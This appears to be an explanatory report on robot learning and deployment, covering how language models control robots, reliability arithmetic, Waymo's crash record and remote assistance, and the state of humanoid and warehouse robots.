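A model's success depends heavily on how developers connect it to the robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several older models on kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. When the models moved the robot's hand directly, the best completed 5.5% of the tasks. The researchers then gave the models a cursor they could place on the camera image to identify the object at that point and its distance. On a ten-task subset, this raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%.

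Nie and colleagues reached 99.9% on LIBERO's standard tasks using GPT-6 Astra without further training. The model worked out the steps of each task from a few successful demonstrations. It then chose each step and checked the result, while other software measured distances, avoided collisions and controlled contact. The newer model must have contributed to the improvement over Berman and colleagues' results, but so did this division of labour, which left GPT-6 Astra with the recognition and planning that language models already do well.

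Timing is harder to delegate when a robot has to keep its balance. Berman and colleagues estimated that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could issue one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The models would have to be 200 to 400 times faster to keep up, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model computed its next command. Longer reasoning, which contributed much to recent progress in mathematics and programming, had little effect on most of the robot tasks.

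General-purpose models can also misread a scene. In one of Berman and colleagues' trials with a real robot dog, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot toward its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* that such misreadings can make a safety-trained model act unsafely. Five Claude models nearly always behaved safely when the researchers described everyday situations in text. When the models controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so failure rates would be lower in ordinary use.

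The evidence on force and touch is more mixed. Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key and spread peanut butter using cameras alone. The designer of the challenges that included these tasks told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had expected both to require force sensing and had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. Still, the robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average across his challenges, according to Rivière and Denain, and took about five times as long as a person to use the key.

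Performance on precision tasks may be catching up. Playground measured no progress on these tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but the leading policy's odds on them rose 21-fold in the next three months. These odds compare policies with each other, so the leading policy may still fail most of the time.

### Small models may gain less

Many efficiency gains in language models depend on scale, so robot developers who train small models may miss much of the benefit. Gundlach and colleagues estimated an efficiency gain of about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP and more than 3,000-fold at about 10^22. A straight line between these points on logarithmic axes gives roughly 700-fold at 2 × 10^20 FLOP, the size of a typical robot research run. A group training a robot policy from scratch with that much compute might therefore get about a fifth of the benefit that the largest language models got from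 the same inventions.

That estimate is very rough, because it is based on only two data points from language models. It also matters less for companies such as Nvidia, whose training runs are much larger. But even their policies have to be small enough to run on on-board chips, and a method that relies on huge datasets helps less when a task has only 50 hours of recordings.

Pretraining and distillation can transfer some of the gains from large models to small ones. Nie and colleagues propose letting GPT-6 Astra work out a new task slowly, then using its successful attempts to train a fast policy for the robot. This would pass on the large model's planning, but a small policy can't copy skills that no large model has yet, such as loading laundry.

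### Could AI design better ways to learn?

Robots' shortage of data would matter much less if they could learn from as few examples as a person does. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI systems could invent a learning method that makes this possible. It predicts that AI will become better than people at AI research, which will speed up research even without many more chips. The AI systems would then search for learning methods that need far less data.

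Forethought argues that AI methods developed on software tasks may carry over to robots, because a training method generalises much more widely than a model trained with it. A network trained on chess is no use at Go, but DeepMind used the same method, AlphaZero, to train networks for both games. Transformers were developed for text and also work for images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters on the savannah, and people now use it to understand string theory. AI companies could also try their methods on a few physical tasks and revise the ones that fail.

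The companies would still need data from each job. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people per job could wear cameras for four months, providing about 300 years of experience. At 40 hours a week, that is nearly 700,000 hours per job, not far below the largest collections of human video today. Forethought guesses that with such data, AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the rapid research phase.

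The argument that learning methods transfer is persuasive, since transformers are already used for robots as well as text. The claim that AI will find methods that need so little data is weaker. Forethought concedes that nobody knows how much data efficiency has improved in language models so far. It also accepts that if many gains depend on scale, a shortage of chips could plausibly stop research from accelerating. Robots would also have to learn whatever video leaves out, such as touch, by practicing in real time.

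Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's work and estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and that it attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the findings.

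METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. Putting a dish in a rack is also a well-specified task, but a real robot cannot practise it at computer speed. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight Anthropic researchers with no robotics expertise split into two teams to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the other team. This is encouraging for robot programming, but eight people are too few to give a reliable figure.

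### Experiments in real time

Faster design and training speed up research less when tests on real robots take up much of the schedule. Suppose a team spends six days designing and training a policy and four days testing it. If AI made the design and training ten times faster, the cycle would shrink from 10 days to 4.6, so research would go only about twice as fast. Even if design and training took no time, each cycle would still take four days.

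Tests also take longer as robots improve, because rarer failures take more trials to measure. The table gives the number of trials needed for the difference between two policies to become statistically significant. Each trial is assumed to take three minutes, including resetting the scene.

| Success rates to tell apart | Trials of each policy | Time on one robot | Time on 20 robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
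| 69% and 75% | about 430 | 43 hours | about 2 hours |
| 99% and 99.5% | about 2,300 | 230 hours | about 12 hours |

A company that can afford 20 robots can therefore remove most of the delay. Smaller groups can share the work. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes RoboArena, a community service that runs developers' policies on robots and ranks the policies by pairwise comparisons, which reduces the number of trials. But sharing depends on goodwill. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that volunteered to assess policies often failed to finish their assigned evaluations.

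Simulation saves even more time. At three minutes each, the Toyota Research Institute's 47,000 simulated trials would have taken one real robot 98 days of continuous operation. But simulation is less reliable for manipulation than for moving around, so developers of robot hands still have to confirm many of their results on real objects. Faster AI research should therefore help self-driving vehicles and walking robots sooner than robot hands.

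Extra robots also can't shorten a single test. A 30-minute task takes 30 minutes on every robot, and a policy that learns from its own mistakes needs several rounds of practice, one after another. Wear takes even longer to measure. An engineer has to run a robot hand for 12 weeks without a break to find out whether it still works after 2,000 hours of use.

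## How reliable must a machine be before it can work unsupervised?

The reliability a machine needs depends on how much harm its failures do and how easily someone can put them right. Failing one time in a hundred is tolerable for a laundry robot that folds towels, but not for a car if each failure means hitting someone. A car's safety is also hard to prove, because deaths are so rare that a fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that it causes fewer of them than human drivers do.

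A robot that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of completing five attempts in a row, so a company would rarely need more than a few takes to film a flawless demo. Over a full day of work, the same robot would fail about one in ten attempts.

### Long tasks and second attempts

Small failure rates add up when a task has many steps. Suppose cleaning a kitchen takes 50 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time, and any failure spoils the job. The chance of finishing is 0.99^50, or about 61%. At 99.9% per step, it rises to about 95%. To finish 99 kitchens out of 100, the robot would need to succeed at 99.98% of its steps.

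This overstates the problem for a machine that can notice a failure and try again. If the robot notices 90% of its failed steps and gets one more attempt at each, with the same 99% chance of success, its failure rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.11%. It then finishes about 95% of kitchens.

Retrying works only if the failure is reversible and the second attempt has a fair chance of succeeding. A robot can pick up a dropped spoon but can't mend a smashed glass, and a bag too slippery for its gripper will probably slip again. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If most of them happen in a few unusually cluttered kitchens, the robot will finish more than 61% of jobs even without retrying, because jobs in the other kitchens will rarely fail.

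### Failures as staff time

Failures that do no damage matter mainly because someone has to spend time fixing them. The next table shows this for an imaginary warehouse robot that picks 10,000 items in a 20-hour day, where each failure takes a worker two minutes to clear.

| Success rate | Failures per day | Staff time per day | Robots one worker on duty could look after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
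| 99% | 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 6 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 20 minutes | 60 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 2 minutes | 600 |

Rivière and Denain interviewed roboticists who put the reliability of warehouse picking robots above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. In this example, raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of robots per worker from six to sixty.

### What ten times fewer failures would cost

If failures followed a power law in the amount of data, cutting them to a tenth would take 100 times as much data at an exponent of 0.5 and about 2,150 times as much at 0.3. A robot that reached 90% success with 1,000 hours of recordings would then need 100,000 hours to reach 99% at the first exponent and about 2.15 million hours at the second.

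| Success rate | Hours needed at exponent 0.5 | Hours needed at exponent 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 | about 2.2 million |
| 99.9% | 10 million | about 4.6 billion |

The largest collections today hold about a million hours, so at the lower exponent even 99% would be out of reach by this route.

Failures may well not follow the law that far. Xiaomi's success rates, which gave the estimate of 0.3, stop at 75%, and the last failures often have different causes from the early ones. A new policy may fail because it is clumsy in general, which more varied data can fix, while a nearly perfect one may fail because of glare on the camera or two napkins stuck together. If the sensors can't detect the cause, more recordings won't help and the curve will flatten. But a developer may be able to fix an easily identified cause with far less data than the curve implies.

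Suppose stuck napkins cause half of a robot's failures. A few hundred recordings of people separating napkins might eliminate most of those failures. Getting the same improvement from recordings of ordinary folding would take four times the original data at an exponent of 0.5 and ten times at 0.3. But as the developer removes each cause, the remaining ones are rarer, and finding enough examples of them takes longer, as it does with rare events in driving.

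Better sensors can also make reliable operation easier to achieve, as the wrist camera did in Xu and colleagues' tests of precision. So can a fallback rule that makes the machine stop and call for help when its confidence is low. If the warehouse robot fails at 1% of its picks but detects nine-tenths of those failures in time to stop, only 10 a day go unnoticed instead of 100. But if it also stops needlessly on 2% of the picks it would have completed, it calls for help about 290 times a day, which takes far more staff time than the original failures did. Such a rule is most useful where an unnoticed failure is much worse than a delay, as it is on a road.

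### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Suppose a car has a probability r of a fatal crash in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

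If a machine completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. By this rule, a developer who wants to show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or 150 hours of testing at three minutes each.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies this calculation to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. Each death raises the requirement. After one death in n miles, the upper bound on the rate is about 4.7/n, so the fleet would need 435 million miles.

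Even a car with a death rate 80% below the human rate would have a 45% chance of missing the target, with at least one death in 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to answer harder questions.

| What the fleet would show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, given no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
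| Its rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Its rate is below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance that the test misses a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in about six years. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now drives that far in less than three days. At about 4 million miles a week, it would cover 275 million miles in 16 months, but 11 billion would take 53 years. Waymo could reach this pace only by carrying passengers, so it gathered most of the evidence after deciding to deploy.

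### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first row of the table. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it has published.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
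| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious or fatal injury | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |

The figures include every crash in these categories that involved contact with a Waymo in traffic, regardless of fault. For human drivers, Waymo uses police crash records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles per mile for both Waymo and human drivers, because police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, and counting crashes instead of vehicles would make human drivers look safer than they are.

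The advantage is too large to be luck. With only three serious crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, but even 85% would be a very large improvement. Waymo reported a 90% reduction over its first 127 million miles and 92% in its update at 170 million, so its record improved as the service grew. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) draws the same conclusion and adds that Waymo must now repeat the result elsewhere.

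The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 65% below the human rate in Los Angeles and 90% below it in San Francisco, mostly because the human rate it uses for San Francisco is 2.7 times the one it uses for Los Angeles. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, its overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

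Waymo's comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers as well as old cars, so the result doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to make that comparison, or one with taxi drivers. The age of the cars seems to matter little, since in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

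Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car, and that airbags go off even in an empty car. Even if half of all Waymo's miles were empty and only the other half counted, its injury-crash rate would double to about 1.3 per million miles, still 64% below the human rate of 3.8.

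### What nobody has proved about deaths

The record does not yet show that Waymo causes fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result. It has had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, so at most about three were fatal. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so Waymo's count could be anywhere from zero to about the human average. Even with no deaths, its 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that the 3/n rule requires.

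That national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving, since it includes motorcycles, heavy trucks and freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider Waymo's data limited because catastrophic crashes are rare and its cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. A good record on city streets is weak evidence of safety on freeways, where a mistake at high speed is more likely to kill.

There are still good reasons to expect fewer deaths. Serious injuries and deaths often have the same causes, and Waymo's cars don't speed, drink or look at a phone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the simulated results depend on the accuracy of Waymo's own simulator, so they cannot replace a count of real deaths.

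### When the software changes

The 3/n rule assumes a constant rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software and has also changed its hardware. Its 271.3 million miles come from many versions, some no longer in use, and strictly the count should restart with each new version.

Suppose a version stays in use for six weeks and covers 24 million miles. Human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo, at its usual rate, about 16, so a serious decline in safety would show up quickly. But even if no one died, we could conclude only that the version's death rate was less than about 11 times the human rate.

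Waymo argues that most of its miles are recent because its fleet has grown, and that safety researchers routinely pool data on different versions of a technology, such as automatic braking from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the programme has prevented injuries, but it cannot show that the latest update is safe. To judge each update, Waymo relies on tests before release and on a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can check the crash counts much more easily than those tests.

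### Remote assistance

A robotaxi doesn't have to resolve every situation itself if it can stay safe while it waits for advice. In *Advice, not control*, Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for about 43 cars, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. The agents respond to requests rather than watching particular cars. If a car can't work out how to proceed, perhaps because a delivery van has blocked the lane, it sends a request, and an agent may suggest a path around the van, which the car can reject.

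The same figures give an upper limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly rides if the agents are never idle.

Remote assistance greatly lowers the reliability a company needs. If each car got stuck once every 100 miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need help 40,000 times. If each case took one minute, four agents on duty around the clock could handle the average load, but the company would need many more for busy periods. A power cut that disabled traffic lights across a city could leave hundreds of cars needing help at once.

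Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars request remote assistance. Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers, and all seven refused to give a figure, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Replying for the trucking company Aurora, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, said only that the frequency "varies". Waymo's reply to Markey states that requests per mile have fallen and that its software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. The Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai told investors in its *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (Peng, Lou and Wang, 2026) that more efficient remote assistance was among its cost savings.

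The companies also differ in what remote staff may do. Aurora's staff can only give advice, and a truck that gets no answer is designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. If they rarely do so, the service is hardly remote-controlled, but outsiders can't tell because Tesla hasn't published how often it happens.

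Markey's office worries about delays between the car and the remote agent, which at Waymo are typically 150 milliseconds one way for American staff and 250 for those in the Philippines. Such delays would matter a great deal if the agent were steering, but they matter less when the agent is advising a car that controls its own brakes. Bad advice is a more convincing concern. US accident investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it incorrect information, even though the car can reject unsafe suggestions.

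### Limits on place and task

Restricting where a machine works removes many of the situations in which it would fail. Waymo's crash data comes from cities with little snow, and its cars have driven relatively few freeway miles. Analysts see Waymo's use of pre-mapped roads as a weakness in the data, but it also helped the company start service before its software could handle all roads. However, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that, as Waymo spreads to 15 US cities and beyond, its cars keep encountering new situations they are not prepared for.

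Warehouse operators apply similar limits. According to Rivière and Denain, Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows items as varied as books and bags of sweets, works in a zone closed to people and signals for help with the few items it can't handle. Cleaning robots from Loki Robotics have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, where the surroundings are less controlled. In many of the unusual cases, a person had to operate them remotely, so these deployments are closer to a pilot than to unsupervised work.

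Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that in an internal test in 2025, a pair of Dyna Robotics arms running the company's DYNA-1 model did one narrow task, folding napkins, for 24 hours with no human help. They folded more than 700 at 60% of human speed, though Rivière and Denain give the total as more than 850. The success rate was 99.4%, or about four bad napkins in 700. If each bad napkin had stopped the robot, its chance of getting through the day would have been about 1.5%. To run that long, it therefore had to recover from mistakes as well as avoid them.

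The ability to recover from errors matters commercially because, according to Dyna, many robot models run into errors a few hours into a shift and need a person to restart them (SiliconANGLE, 2025). DYNA-1 had to take a single napkin from a stack and recover when it picked up several.

Dyna then put its robots to work for paying customers. At Monster Laundry, they folded more than 200,000 towels for 10 commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check, according to Rivière and Denain. The other 1% was about 2,000 towels, or 22 a day, which a worker could refold in a few minutes. heise online reports that Dyna's robots run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries.

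Towels and napkins are unusually well suited to robots because they are all much alike and a bad fold does no damage. Clothes are harder to fold. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeed with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of more difficult items such as jeans. A laundry that used such a robot on customers' clothes would have to refold a quarter of the difficult items.

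## Why have robotaxis spread further than general-purpose robots?

A robotaxi does one job, on roads designed for cars, and has to avoid touching anything but the road. A general-purpose robot has to do many jobs in unfamiliar places, and nearly all of those jobs involve touching things. These two differences probably explain most of the gap in deployment, though robotaxi developers have also had more time and money. The gap is much smaller for robots that, like robotaxis, do a single job in suitable surroundings.

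### Robotaxis in service

Waymo has the largest robotaxi service in the United States. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the company's statements at the time.

| Date | Cars | Rides per week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | about 700 | 100,000 |
| Spring 2025 | about 1,500 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | about 3,000 | 400,000 |
| September 2026 | at least 3,800 | roughly 640,000 (estimate) |

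By October 2026, Waymo's fleet had reached about 4,000 cars, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026). It served 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026).

The September estimate extrapolates from California, which publishes ride counts. Hubbard reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there that month, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. Waymo had a little over 2,100 cars in the state, according to a breakdown by city in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), so each car averaged about 24 rides a day. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, the whole fleet provided about 640,000 rides a week. Herger's guess of 4 million a month, or more than 900,000 a week, is probably too high because it assumes 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, more than the monthly average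 for the whole state in July and August.

Mileage overstates how much useful work the cars do. Between the second and third quarters, Waymo's California mileage rose 18% to 33.3 million, while rides fell 3%. The share of miles with no rider on board rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet grew faster than demand, that cars were driving around areas Waymo was about to open, or that a pause in freeway service left them badly distributed.

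California's data also include a rare figure on remote help. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, about once every 206 miles, or four times per 100 rides. The count may leave out requests that cars made without stopping.

The other large fleets are Chinese. Baidu's Apollo Go service gave 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, according to the company's results. It reached 250,000 rides a week that October, about six months after Waymo did. In November 2025, Pony.ai reported 961 robotaxis and WeRide nearly 750. These figures are a year old, and the fleet counts may include cars that still carry a safety operator.

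### Robots sold and robots at work

Companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026) includes a breakdown of these shipments by the research firm Counterpoint.

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
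| Producing data and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Service and guidance | about 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

About 3,900 humanoids therefore went to factories and warehouses, roughly the number of cars Waymo has. More humanoids than that went to research and data production, so part of the demand for robots comes from the shortage of robot data.

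A robot in a factory may still do little useful work. The Chinese company Unitree has been placing humanoids in car factories since 2024. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, said that they do only simple assembly, work less efficiently than people and need retraining for each new task. Nobody publishes a count of humanoids that work unsupervised, but the number must be far below 22,000.

Warehouse robots are much further along. Amazon has more than a million, although Rivière and Denain note that most have limited autonomy. Amazon's picking arm, Vulcan, works at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but a worker still has to bring it to the right place.

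The best-known factory test of 2026 took place on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Google DeepMind announced the results on November 10. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids took loose metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), one model kept track of the job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands.

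Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the robots needed only a few weeks of further training for the task and that their performance dropped little when they moved to the real lines. His statements, reported by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), are encouraging evidence of transfer from the laboratory to a factory.

The 96% success rate is hard to judge, though, because Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or how fast the line ran, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. If the rate applies to each bracket and a container holds ten, only about two-thirds of containers would be correct. Google calls the project a proof of concept, so it doesn't yet count as deployment.

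### Epoch AI's review of tasks

In their February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain placed 14 tasks in five stages of development.

| Stage | What robots have shown | Moving around | Handling objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Underwater inspection | Warehouse picking |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Food delivery, carrying people inside buildings | None |
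| Validated in the lab | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | None | Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom, sorting parcels |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills under severe constraints | None | Cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash, watering plants, connecting cables in a PC, inserting small objects |
| Early research | Fragments of the task | None | Assembling furniture, cooking |

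All three navigation tasks in the review had left the laboratory, but only one of the eleven handling tasks had. Robotaxis did not receive a separate rating, but they appear in the review as the leading example of navigation in practice.

The ratings depend on how broadly the review defines each task. Cleaning a kitchen includes loading the dishwasher, putting things away and wiping surfaces. Figure's humanoid could load plates and add detergent, but it did not handle forks and knives. For furniture assembly, the robot must assemble a model of furniture that was not in its training data. In the closest attempt, a robot at Berkeley only held planks in place while a person drove the screws. Warehouse picking does not require the robot to work somewhere new. Dyna Robotics' commercial work would have earned a higher rating if the laundry task had covered only towels.

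Robots have progressed on some tasks since February. Robotera's robots now sort parcels in working depots, so that task has probably reached the pilot stage. No robot in the review had closed a trash bag, but by July a humanoid controlled by Google's Gemini Robotics 2 tied one in 44% of attempts, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Dyna's success with the lockbox key is progress on inserting small objects, though the robot would also have to work with unfamiliar keys to meet the review's standard.

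Robots have made less progress in cleaning kitchens and assembling furniture. Nvidia's GR00T 2 assembled three kinds of toy almost without failure, but assembling unfamiliar furniture would also require tools and a new plan. In April, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had found that robots failed at about 88% of household tasks.

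### Precision and contact

Rivière and Denain think navigation is ahead of manipulation mainly because it tolerates larger errors. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course without harm when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane can drift 75 centimetres either way before it leaves the lane. In Xu and colleagues' simulated peg test, reducing the clearance by one millimetre could increase the number of demonstrations needed more than tenfold.

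But rare, serious mistakes are much less acceptable in driving, which helps explain why engineers could get a car to follow a road long before they could trust it without a driver.

A clearer difference between robotaxis and general-purpose robots is what they have to touch. A car should touch only the road, which its tyres usually grip predictably. A robot hand has to press, pull and twist objects whose weight and friction are not known in advance and are hard to simulate.

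Humanoids show how much the kind of contact matters. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, beating Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. The same month, Wang explained why humanoids were still less efficient than people at simple factory work. Running also involves contact, but the track is flat and hard, and each stride is much like the last. A worker at an assembly station may handle a different part, in a different position, every few seconds.

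### The number of joints

Steering and speed are enough to control a car's path. The Unitree G1 humanoid has 29 joints, and Apollo's five-fingered hand alone has 22, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. If each control had ten possible settings, a car would have 100 combinations and the hand 10^22. These numbers exaggerate the difficulty, because learned policies don't try every combination and fingers usually move together, but a robot with more joints can still go wrong in more ways.

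Google's July tests somewhat support this explanation. With simple two-fingered grippers, its Gemini Robotics 2 model succeeded at 74% of general pick-and-place tasks and 90% of precise insertions. With the five-fingered hands, it sealed a ziplock bag 40% of the time and used a dustpan 32% of the time. But the tasks were different, so the number of joints may not explain the gap.

Comparing two tasks from the same tests again suggests that contact makes manipulation difficult. With the same hand and joints, the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Screwing a bulb in is probably harder because the robot first has to line up the threads, which are already aligned when it unscrews one. Tiangong's sprint also suggests that developers can control many joints well when the task is repetitive and they can train the robot for it in simulation.

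### One job or many

Comparing robotaxis with general-purpose robots partly means comparing a specialised machine with an unspecialised one. A robotaxi encounters a huge variety of scenes, but its job is always to carry people along roads. A general-purpose robot might have to fold a shirt, open a jar and mop up a spill.

Specialised robots have spread widely too. Robot vacuums and lawn mowers already make up a $10 billion market, according to Rivière and Denain, and Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving trucks in remote mines. The vehicle equivalent of a general-purpose robot would be able to drive on a farm track, load luggage and carry a parcel up the stairs, and nobody sells one.

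The variety of jobs matters because skills often don't transfer from one job to another. Waymo can apply most of what it learned about junctions in San Francisco to Nashville, even though new cities present some unfamiliar situations. Learning to tighten a screw helps a robot much less with folding a sheet. Broad pretraining is starting to change this, but Rivière and Denain found that most demonstrations gave no evidence of transfer.

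### Recordings, standard vehicles and money

Self-driving companies could learn from recordings of ordinary driving, which Tesla got from its customers, while robot companies for years had to pay people to operate robots to collect data.

The largest manipulation datasets now hold more hours than Waymo's scaling study used, so a shortage of hours can no longer be the whole explanation for why robotaxis have spread further. Manipulation data also has to cover many more tasks than driving data. A million hours divided equally among 2,000 tasks leaves only 500 hours for each.

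Waymo also started with a mature machine. It fits sensors and computers to cars from established manufacturers, such as the Zeekr vans mentioned in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The cars' brakes and steering already worked reliably, and the roads already had lane markings, signs and traffic laws. Companies building humanoid robots are still developing both the hardware and the software. Batteries also limit robots, since even the best four-legged ones run for only about two hours.

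A lack of suitable bodies doesn't explain every failure, though. Factories have used precise, durable robot arms for decades, and those arms could physically do many tasks that no policy can yet perform. Software may also reduce the need for one standard body, since Gemini Robotics 2.5 can control both Apollo 2 and a pair of fixed arms with two-fingered grippers.

Robotaxi developers have spent far more than most robot companies. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and some smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). That quarterly loss is about as much as the humanoid maker Figure has ever raised.

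General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise but still stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. The wide deployment of robotaxis also does not yet show that the business is profitable, given the losses at Other Bets.

### Moravec's paradox

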